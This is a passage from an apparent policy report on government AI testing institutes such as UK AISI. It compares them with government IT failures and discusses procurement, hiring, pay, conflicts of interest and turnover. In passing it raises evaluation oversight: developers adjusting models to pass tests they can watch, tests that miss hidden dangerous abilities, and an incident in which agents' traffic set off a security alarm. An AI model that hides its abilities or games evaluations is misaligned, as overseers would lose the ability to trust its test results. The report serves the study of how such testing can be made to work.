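However, UK AISI published its account a week after the first alert, whereas CMS changed very little after two years of written warnings. This is some evidence that a small technical organisation can correct itself faster than a large department with dozens of suppliers. But it is only one incident, and it was unusually easy to notice because the agents' traffic set off a security alarm. A test that underestimated a model would not have set one off.

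### Which lessons still apply

Some lessons from government IT failures matter little to today's AI testing institutes. These institutes don't have to plan for a quarter of a million website visitors in one morning or persuade thousands of nurses to change how they work. They also have little need for a systems integrator while most of their tools are their own.

The NHS programme is a closer match than defenders of this third view might expect, because it depended on unwilling partners. The Department of Health could not deliver the 160 trusts it had promised CSC, and UK AISI's plans also depend on organisations it doesn't control. The access problem is therefore partly an old problem in government IT, and the NHS case suggests that officials should not commit to a programme of work until they know the other parties will take part. An institute could keep enough other work going, such as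 research on methods and tests of public models, to stay useful if a developer or a foreign government refuses to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly urge the institute to develop roles beyond pre-release testing.

Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them, which was a problem at HealthCare.gov. The developer that receives UK AISI's findings can fix the faults in its model, but may have a commercial reason to release it on time.

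Outside checks matter more for an institute than they did for HealthCare.gov, because users won't reveal an institute's mistakes. CMS skipped the full end-to-end test that would have shown whether its site worked. The equivalent for an institute would be to give its testers a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and see whether they found it. UK AISI has said it intends to have METR, the non-profit testing group, review the July incident. Reviews of evaluations that appeared to go well would be at least as useful, since those are where a missed danger could stay hidden.

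The third view also leaves out the need for skilled staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. The Commons committee credits the institute's success to talent and voluntary cooperation. Even with full access and strong legal powers, an institute without good testers would produce weak evaluations and have nobody able to recognise that they were weak.

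## Did missing in-house expertise cause the failures?

One argument for public testing institutes is that HealthCare.gov and the NHS programme failed because officials lacked technical skill. The auditors also blamed changing requirements, poor supervision and unrealistic deadlines, and we can't tell from two projects which cause mattered most. Studies of many projects can help answer that, and so can a case in which one agency tried to build the same system twice.

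### Why famous failures mislead

People remember HealthCare.gov because it failed, which makes it a poor guide to what causes failure. Suppose a government runs 100 projects, 80 of them have too few technical staff, and 20 fail. If staffing made no difference, about 16 of the 20 failures would still have too few technical staff. Someone who studied only the failures might well blame the shortage, although it would be just as common among the successes.

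Brookings' *Mega-Scale IT projects in the public sector* compares HealthCare.gov with the Virtual Case File, a records system that the FBI abandoned in 2005. It finds that people without technical training made important decisions on both projects, and concludes that expertise is critical. But the comparison includes no successful project, so it can't show whether the managers of successful projects were any better trained.

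Surveys can also exaggerate how often projects fail. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) describes two well-known studies, including the Standish Group's Chaos Report, that found almost no successes among projects costing more than $6 million. Other researchers criticised the opaque way such studies gathered their data, and found no sign of a general crisis when they examined organisations' IT projects directly.

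### How public projects compare with private ones

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the budgets and expected benefits of 1,471 IT projects with the results. On average, the projects cost $167 million and ran 27% over budget. One in six was a "black swan", the paper's term for a rare and very damaging surprise. These projects ran 200% over budget and almost 70% over schedule on average.

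Public agencies ran 92% of the projects, and the researchers found little difference between those projects and the rest. The rest numbered only about 120, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, private companies have IT disasters too. The clothing company Levi Strauss budgeted less than $5 million for a new IT system and ended up taking a $192.5 million charge against its earnings.

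Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, used a larger and more balanced sample of 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. They got about half of these from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 firms, some of which supplied data on their clients' projects. The main results by sector were:

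| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with overrun data | 2,759 | 1,748 |
| Average estimated cost | $8.8 million | $4.0 million |
| Final cost as a multiple of the estimate, median | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Final cost as a multiple of the estimate, average | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Final cost as a multiple of the estimate, worst case | 240 | 280 |

The averages make government look much worse, with an overrun of 110% against 40%. But a few disasters can dominate an average, and overruns in this sample follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The researchers' best fit covers 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates. For a project in that group, the chance that the final cost exceeds *x* times the estimate is roughly:

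(*x* / 2)^−1.3

About 41% of these projects would therefore cost more than four times their estimates, and 5% would cost more than 20 times their estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the pattern of large overruns in the US government data and that in the firms' data.

The private figures probably make private projects look better than they are. The researchers asked 367 firms for data, and the few that agreed may well manage their projects better than those that refused. The study also leaves out cancelled projects, so it would exclude the Virtual Case File.

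A typical IT project in either the public or the private sector finishes close to its budget, and both sectors produce disasters. This counts against explanations that apply only to government, such as elections or civil service pay. It doesn't rule out missing expertise as a cause, because a clothing company can also be an uninformed buyer.

### The risk in one large contract

The 2011 figures imply that most projects stayed within budget. If six projects have budgets of £100 each, an average overrun of 27% means a total overspend of £162. If one of them overspends by £200, the other five must underspend by £38 in total, or about 8% each.

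Coming in under budget doesn't always mean success, however. It usually means that the project's budget was cut, according to *Double Whammy* (2013), a working paper from the same research group. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that half of public projects in the previous four years had budget cuts, averaging 75%.

By the same figures, one large contract is riskier than several small ones. A government that signs a single £60 million contract has a one-in-six chance of paying £180 million. If it signs six £10 million contracts with the same odds, the expected total is still about £76 million, but the chance of spending more than £100 million falls from 17% to about 6%, because at least three of the six would have to go badly wrong. The government can also sign the contracts one at a time and stop if the early ones go badly.

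This works only if the contracts can fail separately. HealthCare.gov had about 60 contracts, but a fault in the identity system kept users out of everything behind it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated this kind of chain reaction in a system of 300 components. About half had no links to others, while one had links to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran and passed its overrun on to the components linked to it. The results had a similar pattern of extreme overruns. This makes linked parts a plausible cause, but the researchers assumed that each overrun would spread in full and did not test the mechanism on real projects.

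The evidence on whether larger or longer projects overrun more is mixed. The 2022 study found much the same pattern of large overruns in small, medium and large projects, and in short and long ones. But half of its projects were estimated to cost $700,000 or less, so it is weak evidence about programmes that cost billions. The projects in *Overspend?* were much larger, with an average initial budget of $130 million, and each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk.

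Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise managers to break big projects into smaller, simpler and shorter ones. A testing institute could do this by buying evaluations that are each useful on their own. One contract for a complete testing platform would be riskier, and so would a set of small contracts for parts that only work together.

### Do better buyers get better results?

The most direct evidence on buyers' skill comes from *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020). It covers 122,533 US federal contracts for services and building works between 2010 and 2015, awarded by 96 bureaus, the units that make up federal agencies. It measures each bureau's competence using a government survey in which employees rated the overall quality of their unit's work.

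Simply comparing agencies gives a misleading answer. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence ratings, but their contracts had worse delays and overruns than those of the two lowest-rated agencies, the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs, probably because highly competent agencies buy things that are harder to deliver.

The researchers needed something that changed a bureau's competence without changing the difficulty of its contracts. They used the deaths of employees, reasoning as follows:

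1. Whether an employee dies in a given year has nothing to do with how hard the bureau's contracts are.
2. A death disrupts the office, especially if the employee was well paid and under 50, or worked in the state where the contractor was doing the job. Competence ratings are lower where such deaths occur.
3. If contracts also go worse in those bureaus, the loss of competence is the likely cause.
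4. Dividing the drop in contract performance by the drop in competence gives the size of the effect.

For example, a death in the same state lowered competence by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely bureaus differ) and performance on cost by 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.14 gives an effect of competence on cost performance of about 0.4. The researchers' estimate, from the unrounded figures, is 0.47.

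Using both kinds of death, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in competence cut delays by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and renegotiations by about half. The effect was stronger in bureaus that awarded more complex contracts. Deaths also did more damage before the contract was awarded, when officials were deciding what to ask for, than while the supplier was doing the work. This fits HealthCare.gov, where CMS ordered its main systems before it knew what they had to do.

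The contracts in the study began with a total value of $65.2 billion and ended up costing $109.3 billion. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that overruns would have been $14.7 billion lower, a reduction of one third, if every bureau had been as competent as one at the 90th percentile. Better buyers would therefore reduce overruns substantially, but most of the overrun would remain.

The study has several limitations:

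- It says more about teamwork than technical skill. Competence ratings were most closely related to how well colleagues cooperated. After allowing for cooperation, a unit's ability to recruit skilled people had no detectable relation to cost overruns and only a small one to delays.
- A death could harm a contract directly, for instance by leaving nobody to approve a payment. The researchers argue that their broad measure of competence captures such effects, but this is hard to verify.
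- The effect was not statistically significant when they compared each bureau only with itself over time. This is a weak test, though, because competence ratings changed very little from year to year.
- Half of the contracts were worth less than $87,000. The study also excluded research contracts, because cost and delay are poor measures of whether research succeeded.

An AI evaluation is more like a research contract than a building job. *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes* (Giuffrida and Raiteri, 2022) studied research contracts at the US Air Force Research Lab, using unexpected changes in retirements to separate cause from correlation. With the same budget and number of purchases, one more buyer raised the chance that a contract led to a patent by 2.5 percentage points. This is evidence that having enough buyers matters, but it doesn't show how much technical skill they need.

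### The FBI tried the same job twice

In June 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to improve its main investigative software, including an outdated system for managing case files. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI decided to replace that system with the Virtual Case File and to finish the work sooner than originally planned. SAIC delivered the first version on time in December 2003, but the FBI rejected it because it did not work properly. The FBI ended the project in March 2005, after spending about $170 million.

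The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005) contains evidence for almost every explanation. Requirements kept changing, and one manager estimated that the scope of the wider modernisation project, Trilogy, had grown by about 80%. The FBI paid its contractors' costs plus an award fee, with no firm milestones or penalties. Fifteen people held key IT management roles on Trilogy in about three years. FBI officials with no experience of systems integration acted as the project's systems integrator until late 2003.

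The report also has direct evidence of missing expertise. In early 2004 a group of outside engineers found 37 basic design flaws in the Virtual Case File. One was that a server's backup sat directly underneath it, so a spilled can of soda could destroy both. The engineers said that an engineering approach from the start would have let the FBI act as "an educated consumer", which is much the same as an informed buyer. Contractors who advised the FBI blamed weak contract management more than the terms of the contracts.

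The FBI planned the replacement, Sentinel, more carefully. In March 2006 it hired Lockheed Martin to build the system in four phases for $305 million, and it set aside another $120 million for its own office to manage the work, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit IV* (2008). The inspector general found that the FBI had taken important steps to correct its past planning mistakes. Lockheed Martin also used commercial off-the-shelf components, according to FCW's *FBI pushes back completion date for Sentinel file system* (2009).

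Sentinel still fell badly behind. It was due in December 2009, but in June 2010 the research organisation Mitre estimated finishing it would take another six years and $351 million. That October the FBI took direct control of the work from Lockheed Martin and switched to agile development. It launched Sentinel in July 2012.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Sentinel Program* (2014) found that most employees who answered its survey thought Sentinel had improved the FBI's operations. But only 42% of respondents who used Sentinel's search function said they often got the results they needed.

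Sentinel's success was also smaller than it first appeared. In 2012 the FBI estimated the cost at $441 million, just under its $451 million budget, but the estimate left out two years of operation and maintenance that the budget was supposed to cover. The FBI also dropped some planned functions and kept running older systems that Sentinel was meant to replace.

Sentinel, often presented as the success that followed an earlier failure, stalled for four years under Lockheed Martin despite better planning, a phased contract and a well-funded management office. Progress was much faster after the FBI took charge of development. This is good evidence that an agency sometimes needs people who can direct software development as well as supervise a supplier.

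But besides taking direct control, the FBI adopted agile development and reduced what the system had to do. It also had several more years' experience of what its agents needed, and it inherited the parts Lockheed Martin had already built. Agile alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since HealthCare.gov's developers used it too. The other changes could easily explain some of the improvement.

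### How much each explanation accounts for

The type of contract explains who paid for the failures better than it explains why the systems failed. HealthCare.gov and the Virtual Case File used cost-reimbursement contracts, so the government paid for most of the overruns. The NHS programme used fixed-price contracts, and its suppliers absorbed large losses. All three projects failed to deliver what the government had ordered. One Trilogy manager wanted the FBI to use only fixed-price contracts in future, but acknowledged that it would first have to define its requirements much better.

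Political deadlines probably made the failures worse. Congress gave the FBI $78 million to speed up Trilogy, but even the new computers and network arrived no earlier than about the date the FBI had originally planned. Brookings argues that politics harmed both American projects, although Congress strongly supported the FBI's modernisation and underfunded the rollout of the health insurance law. If opposite political conditions can both lead to failure, politics does little to help predict which projects will fail.

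A tight deadline doesn't always make an IT project fail. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe a Dubai bank that was replacing its core banking system when it announced a merger. The project doubled in size and had to be ready in 18 months, but it finished only 7% late and 18% over its initial estimate. Its leaders kept to the schedule, resisted changes to the scope and split the work into separate modules. CMS also kept to its date for HealthCare.gov, but it let the requirements keep changing.

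Size seems to matter mainly because large projects take longer and have more parts that depend on each other. This explanation fits HealthCare.gov well but the NHS programme only partly, because the programme's national network was also very large and it worked.

Missing expertise has better statistical support than the other explanations, but it doesn't explain most of the failures. In ordinary federal contracts, bringing less competent bureaus up to a high standard would remove about a third of the overruns, and much of that reduction may come from cooperation. Among the famous cases, missing expertise explains the Virtual Case File best. It explains less about the NHS programme, because the same department bought both the successful network and the failed hospital systems. HealthCare.gov falls in between, because CMS had technical staff but made too little use of them.

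These shares can't be added up, because one cause often leads to another. For example, an uninformed buyer is more likely to sign a bad contract or accept an impossible deadline. The evidence supports hiring skilled staff at a testing institute, but it equally supports making sure they work together and have the authority to reject poor work.

Better data would start with a register of every large government and private-sector project, including those later cancelled. The register would record each project's technical staff, type of contract, deadline and links to other systems on the day it is approved, before anyone knows the result. A government could then assign extra technical teams to some projects at random and compare the outcomes. If one project in six normally goes badly wrong and the extra teams cut that rate by a third, the trial would need about 600 projects in each group to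 have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

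## Can government hire and keep people who can test frontier models?

A testing institute has to recruit people whom AI companies also want. UK AISI has hired more than 100 researchers and engineers in three years. Its American counterpart, founded the same month, had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's paper *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025). Part of the gap is due to the British institute's budget, which is about eight times as large. But the two governments also have very different rules about who can join, how quickly and for how long.

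### An exception from open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to whoever wins a fair and open competition, partly to stop ministers and managers from giving them to friends. Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* allows exceptions, and the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, decides what they are.

UK AISI went to the Commission for help in 2024. The people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The two bodies worked out the following arrangement:

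1. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a business case. It argued that the institute had to build a team quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government did not have the necessary AI skills.
2. The Commission gave a "class approval", which covers a type of job. Without one, a department needs the Commission's consent for each exception that pays £97,000 or more, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*.
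3. The Commission attached conditions on the kinds of role and on how the institute chose people, including technical and behavioural interviews.
4. The institute hired a small number of people within those limits, and the department reported on them to the Commission.
5. After monitoring the results, the Commission let the department use more exceptions. It has since extended the method to other organisations.

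The Civil Service Commission publishes the senior appointments every six months. Its list for April to September 2025 (Civil Service Commission, 2025) includes the institute's head of testing and its head of alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend). The head of testing has a 24-month approval under Exception 1, which covers temporary appointments.

According to Civil Service World's *Appointments row*, Exception 1 is for urgent or short-term jobs and does not require the person hired to have any special skill. That makes it an odd way to hire some of the most specialised people in government. The institute could reasonably claim urgency in 2024, but that argument gets weaker every year the institute stays open. The Civil Service Commission (2024) also lists an exception for highly specialist skills, which seems a better fit. It may not allow longer terms,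 because the draft wording in Civil Service World's *Departments to get new freedoms on ‘highly specialist’ appointments* also had a two-year limit.

In 2024–25, departments used exceptions to fair and open competition for 4,498 of 60,544 civil service appointments, or about 7%, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report. UK AISI doesn't seem to rely on them for every job. An AI Safety Institute advert from April 2024 described a senior technical post as "Temporary (not fair and open)". Two years later, the renamed AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* offered up to £135,000 under the civil service's standard promise of fair and open competition, so the high pay doesn't depend on the hiring exception.

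Candidates expect hiring to take a week, and the AI Security Institute probably takes longer. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, and then have two to four interviews, which would be hard to fit into five working days. The process does at least test the right things. The Institute for Law & AI found that American hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess AI specialists quickly, a problem that faster paperwork wouldn't solve.

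### What the institute pays

UK AISI's technical staff get an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend as they like. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advert for a job at the institute, gives the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
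| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At the top of the scale, a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 make £145,000, so more than half of the pay is allowance. The distinction matters for pensions. The institute says it contributes 28.97% of base salary, which comes to about £19,900 a year at level 7. The same percentage of the whole package would be about £42,000. (The programme manager advert quotes £24,624 on pay of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the full amount, so the institute's own documents disagree.)

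This pay is generous by the standards of British public research. In October 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a senior post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*.

AI companies pay far more than UK AISI. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, but doesn't say how many years those packages covered. The institute's top rate is £145,000, which The Star converts to about $195,000. A $2 million package would be worth about ten times that if it covered a single year. Spread over four years, it would be worth $500,000 a year, about two and a half times the top rate, and someone who chose the institute would still give up more than $300,000 a year. These offers probably went to unusually sought-after people, so the typical sacrifice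 may be smaller.

The gap has also probably widened. The 2026 scale for levels 5 and 6 runs from £105,000 to £135,000, the same range as in the April 2024 advert. The starting base salary rose from £54,710 to £55,805, but the allowance at the bottom of the range fell by the same £1,095. The allowance tops up civil service pay to a fixed total, so an ordinary pay rise can leave a new recruit with nothing extra. The AI Security Institute has more freedom at the very top, and in 2025 it said it would consider paying a research director more than the usual £145,000 maximum.

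The institute makes up for some of this with the work itself. It offers staff early access to models from several companies, the chance to publish and freedom from product deadlines. It also gives young people responsibility. Xander Davies, who leads one of its red teams, was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gives as one reason that work on coordination is important and has too few resources.

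The institute can recruit very good people without matching company pay if enough of them care about the work and can afford to earn less. Nobody knows how many such people there are. Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they find the low pay tolerable for a few years.

### The American routes

The Institute for Law & AI's paper is about emergencies in which the federal government would need outside experts within days or weeks, and it covers permanent hiring only in passing. But a testing centre that wants to borrow people from AI companies or universities would face many of the same obstacles.

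The paper identifies three promising ways to bring people in:

| Route | Main attraction | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government can share the cost with the person's employer | It excludes people from for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | It is open to people from private companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
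| Schedule A appointment | It allows a wider range of work | It has no way to share the cost |

Suppose the American centre wants to hire an AI company researcher who has spent years breaking safeguards. It can't use an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act because the employer is a for-profit company. An expert appointment may fail too, since the centre's regular staff already do this work. Schedule A would allow the work, but the researcher would have to accept government pay with no contribution from the company.

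Even these faster routes usually take three to six months. If staff stay for two years and the centre starts looking for a replacement on the day someone leaves, each post will be empty 11% to 20% of the time. In a team of 20, two to four posts will be empty on average. A six-month gap also matters more here than in most offices, because developers release new models every few months.

Security clearances delay hiring further. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get them, and most people in the United States with PhD-level AI training were born abroad. The rules on past drug use also deter some candidates, particularly in Silicon Valley. The centre can avoid part of this problem because most of its evaluations are unclassified.

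Britain is more open to foreign talent. UK AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, although the programme manager advert ruled out sponsorship for that job. But vetting for access to secret material usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the most demanding level usually requires ten. Someone who moves to London for a 24-month appointment would normally finish it before qualifying. This weakens the argument that a government institute can use classified knowledge that private testers lack, because some of its best testers may not have access to it either.

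The federal staff cuts of 2025 made recruitment harder. A hiring freeze applied to most of the government, though some testing jobs might have qualified for its exemptions for national security and public safety roles. The Department of Homeland Security had hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them later resigned or accepted the administration's offer to leave. Those departures don't show how many people the testing centre lost, but it had little room for losses, with just over 20 staff covering evaluations, the security of AI agents, hidden backdoors and several other subjects.

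Congress could remove some of these obstacles. The Institute for Law & AI wants it to create a new hiring authority for AI security specialists, or else extend the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

### Company shares and company habits

People from AI companies often have shares in them, options to buy shares, or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. A tester who keeps these holdings has a financial interest in test results. A bad finding about the former employer could reduce their value, and a bad finding about a rival could increase it.

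American rules address conflicts of interest directly, but they deter recruits. Someone joining for a year may have to sell a holding that could grow much faster than any government salary. The rules could also limit which jobs they can take long after a short period of service.

Selling a stake in an AI company can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold the stake after joining the government. According to The Star, the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. On those figures, a £10,000 stake could have grown to more than £2 million, ignoring new shares issued to others. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. A wealthy investor can make that choice more easily than a 28-year-old engineer whose shares are most of their savings.

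Selling shares removes only the financial interest. Staff may also have friends at their old company, hope to return to it, or share its assumptions about which dangers matter. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving, a former DeepMind researcher, says he once believed that most useful safety research belonged inside AI companies. He now blames that view on "AI lab blinders" and thinks the companies pursue a fairly narrow set of approaches, partly because of groupthink. An institute that hired only from those companies could easily inherit the same narrowness, though Irving's change of mind after leaving suggests that staff can outgrow it.

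Industry experience is also very useful. UK AISI receives no information about how developers train their models, so it helps to employ people who have trained similar ones. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the institute had recruited prominent researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind by January 2025. Other staff came from universities and British intelligence agencies, which should make it harder for one company's habits to dominate.

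The institute's need for access may threaten its independence more than its staff's past employers do. In 2023 British officials asked developers for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, and TIME reports that officials dropped the request, privately admitted that it had been a mistake, and decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more. Lifelong civil servants would have faced the same pressure to stay on good terms with the companies.

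The two sides did agree that the companies would not keep logs of the institute's tests on their computers or make individual testers identify themselves. The government wanted this so that developers couldn't watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. It should also protect testers who find something embarrassing about a possible future employer.

UK AISI's published findings are often unflattering and give little sign that it goes easy on developers, but outsiders can't check whether it is equally tough in its unpublished work.

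A sensible compromise would be to hire from AI companies but keep people away from tests of companies in which they have a stake. If 40 of an institute's 100 testers came from four developers in equal numbers, a test of any one of those developers would exclude ten people and leave 90. A team of 20 with only two biologists would find the rule much harder to follow, because excluding one could leave nobody to check the other's work. Waiting periods before staff can join a developer would give more protection, but they would deter people who plan to serve in government only temporarily.

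### Who leaves, and when

Several of UK AISI's early leaders left after about two years. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member, left in August 2024 after two years in the technology department and its predecessor, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving started work in April 2024 and announced his departure in 2026, giving family reasons. By late November 2026, the institute's careers page described Irving and Yarin Gal, its research director, as former staff.

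The institute's managers have changed too. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott as director. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Jade Leung stayed but moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

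That is a lot of change for a three-year-old organisation. Constant management changes did real harm at the FBI and HealthCare.gov, but UK AISI has kept producing results. It published tests of two OpenAI models on 1 December, after both scientists had left, so its methods and software evidently don't depend on one or two famous people.

Where staff go next matters as much as how long they stay. If they mostly join developers, outsiders will wonder whether they already had those jobs in mind while testing the companies' models. Irving planned to start a non-profit doing alignment research and to continue advising the institute, so the government keeps some of the benefit of his experience. His departure is little evidence of what the other hundred or so technical staff will do.

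The AI Security Institute advertised few vacancies in late 2026. In October its job board had eight entries, four of which only invited expressions of interest, including one for a research director. In late November its careers page showed no technical vacancies, though this may have been a display fault. A short list could mean that staff are staying, but it could equally mean that the institute has paused hiring or finds people without advertising.

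The 24-month appointments could soon push more people out. The head of testing's appointment was approved in April 2025, so it will probably end in the spring of 2027. At the end of a term like this, a department can seek the Commission's consent for an extension, have the person compete openly for a permanent job, or use an exception for making suitable temporary staff permanent. All of these take effort, and a tester with a standing offer from an AI company may not wait for the result.

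Two-year terms make it easier to get started, because a candidate risks little and the Commission can allow more flexibility. But a tester may need months to learn the institute's tools and earn developers' trust. Someone who takes six months to become fully useful spends a quarter of a two-year term getting there, compared with an eighth of a four-year term.

### From a hundred testers to a thousand

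Britain has shown that a government can build a strong team of about a hundred technical staff. Its methods may not work for a much larger one. The number of people an institute has to hire each year just to stay the same size is roughly:

team size ÷ average stay in years

If staff stay for two years on average, a team of 100 has to replace 50 people a year and a team of 1,000 has to replace 500. If all 500 were hired through exceptions, they would equal about 11% of the exceptions the civil service used in 2024–25. When the Commission first agreed to class approvals, they were for a small number of people, and it might not be willing to treat hundreds of jobs a year as exceptional. Doubling the average stay to four years would cut the larger team's replacements to 250 a year.

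Growing from 100 testers to 1,000 would probably raise the institute's pay bill more than tenfold. It has presumably already hired many of the people most willing to take a pay cut, so the next 900 may want more money, and the first 100 would expect the same. Suppose the first 100 earn £120,000 each, or £12 million a year in total. If the institute had to pay all 1,000 testers £200,000 each, it would spend £200 million a year, nearly 17 times as much. Its total regular funding is £66 million a year.

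The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that in the United States, paying hundreds of specialists competitive salaries would be too expensive, and probably impossible under current pay limits. UK AISI has avoided this problem by not trying to match company salaries, but that may only work for a small team. Some of the skills are scarce regardless of salary, since few people know AI and either biology or computer security well.

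The paper's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. The government would vet experts in advance, train them together regularly and call them up in a crisis, with job protection similar to that of military reservists. This would be much cheaper than employing them all permanently. But it would suit emergencies better than routine testing, because new models appear too often to call up reservists for each one. Another problem is that many reservists would work for the companies whose models needed testing.

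It isn't clear that any government needs a thousand testers. The European AI Office's headcount covers all its work, so it is weak evidence of how many testers a regulator needs or can attract.

A few figures would show how far the British approach can grow:

- the share of technical candidates who accept an offer, broken down by seniority and previous employer;
- how long technical staff stay, and how many leave when their first term ends;
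- where they work a year after leaving;
- the average time from application to first day.

The acceptance rate is the most useful of these because it should change first. If it stayed high as the institute grew from 30 technical staff to more than 100, many more people are probably willing to join at current pay. If it fell sharply, the institute may already be close to the largest team it can build without paying much more.

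## Do procurement and budget rules prevent timely testing?

Skilled testers can do little without computers, access to models and a secure place to work. Besides its permanent staff, a testing institute has to buy, borrow or build:

- computing, either rented from a cloud company or installed on its own premises;
- model use, which developers usually charge for by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long;
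- specialist testers for subjects its staff don't cover, such as a virologist for a three-week study;
- secure premises, with networks that can hold classified findings;
- software for running tests and recording what the model did.

Software is the easiest of these to get, since UK AISI gives away its testing tool, Inspect. Secure premises probably take the longest because they need construction and approval, so a young institute may do better to share those of an existing agency. Computing is easy to rent, but American agencies generally have to use cloud services that have passed a federal security review called FedRAMP, which narrows the choice.

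### The main routes and how long they take

British public bodies buy under the Procurement Act 2023, which came into force in February 2025. American agencies mostly follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The European Commission, which houses the AI Office, buys under the EU's Financial Regulation. All three sets of rules place few requirements on small purchases but impose waiting times on large ones so that rival suppliers can bid. Britain and the EU also require a standstill, a pause before signing in which a losing bidder can challenge the result.

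| Buyer | Route | When it applies | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Small purchase | Below about £135,000 for central government | No long fixed wait |
| UK | Open competition | Above that | 25 days for electronic bids, then 8 working days |
| UK | Urgent competition | When the normal period is impractical | 10 days, then usually 8 working days |
| UK | Order under an existing framework agreement | When a suitable framework exists | None |
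| US | Micro-purchase | Up to $15,000 | None |
| US | Simplified purchase | Up to $350,000, or $9 million for commercial products and services | A reasonable time to respond |
| US | Full competition | Above those limits | Usually 15 days' notice, then 30 days for bids |
| US | Other transaction | Only where Congress has allowed it | None |
| EU | Open tender | Above about €140,000 | 32 days for electronic bids, then 10 days |

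Cloud computing is a commercial service, so a testing centre could buy a year's computing under the $9 million limit without going through the slowest kind of competition. But officials are not allowed to split one large need into several small purchases to stay under a limit.

"Other transactions" are agreements that are exempt from most US federal purchasing rules. The Defense Department uses them to commission prototypes, and its Defense Innovation Unit aims to sign them within 60 to 90 days. The Commerce Department can use them for its semiconductor programme, but it isn't clear that this power extends to AI testing.

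Britain's procurement act allows a direct award, without competition, when only one supplier can do the job or in cases of extreme and unforeseeable urgency. It also exempts some research services, and contracts that must be kept outside the rules for national security. A testing institute could use these exemptions for some of its work, but not to buy ordinary laptops.

A disappointed bidder can cause a much longer delay than any of the minimums. In the United States, a timely protest to the Government Accountability Office normally stops the contract while the office considers the protest, which can take 100 days.

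### One tender against the pace of releases

Suppose UK AISI wants a £1 million contract with an outside biology group. Of the periods below, those set by law are the minimums for an open competition, and the rest are illustrative.

| Step | Days | Set by law? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement and get internal approval | 28 | No |
| Advertise and receive bids | 25 | Yes |
| Judge the bids | 21 | No |
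| Announce the winner and wait | About 12 | Yes |
| Sign, set up accounts and brief the testers | 21 | No |
| Total | 107 | 37 days |

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, an average of one every 12 days. At that pace it would release eight or nine more before the biologists started work. Even the 37 days required by law are longer than the 30 days or less that American agencies may get with a model before its first release to outside partners. An urgent competition could cut the legal wait to about 22 days, but that would leave at most about eight of the 30 days for everything else, including the test. It would also be hard to call a release unforeseeable when new ones come every few weeks.

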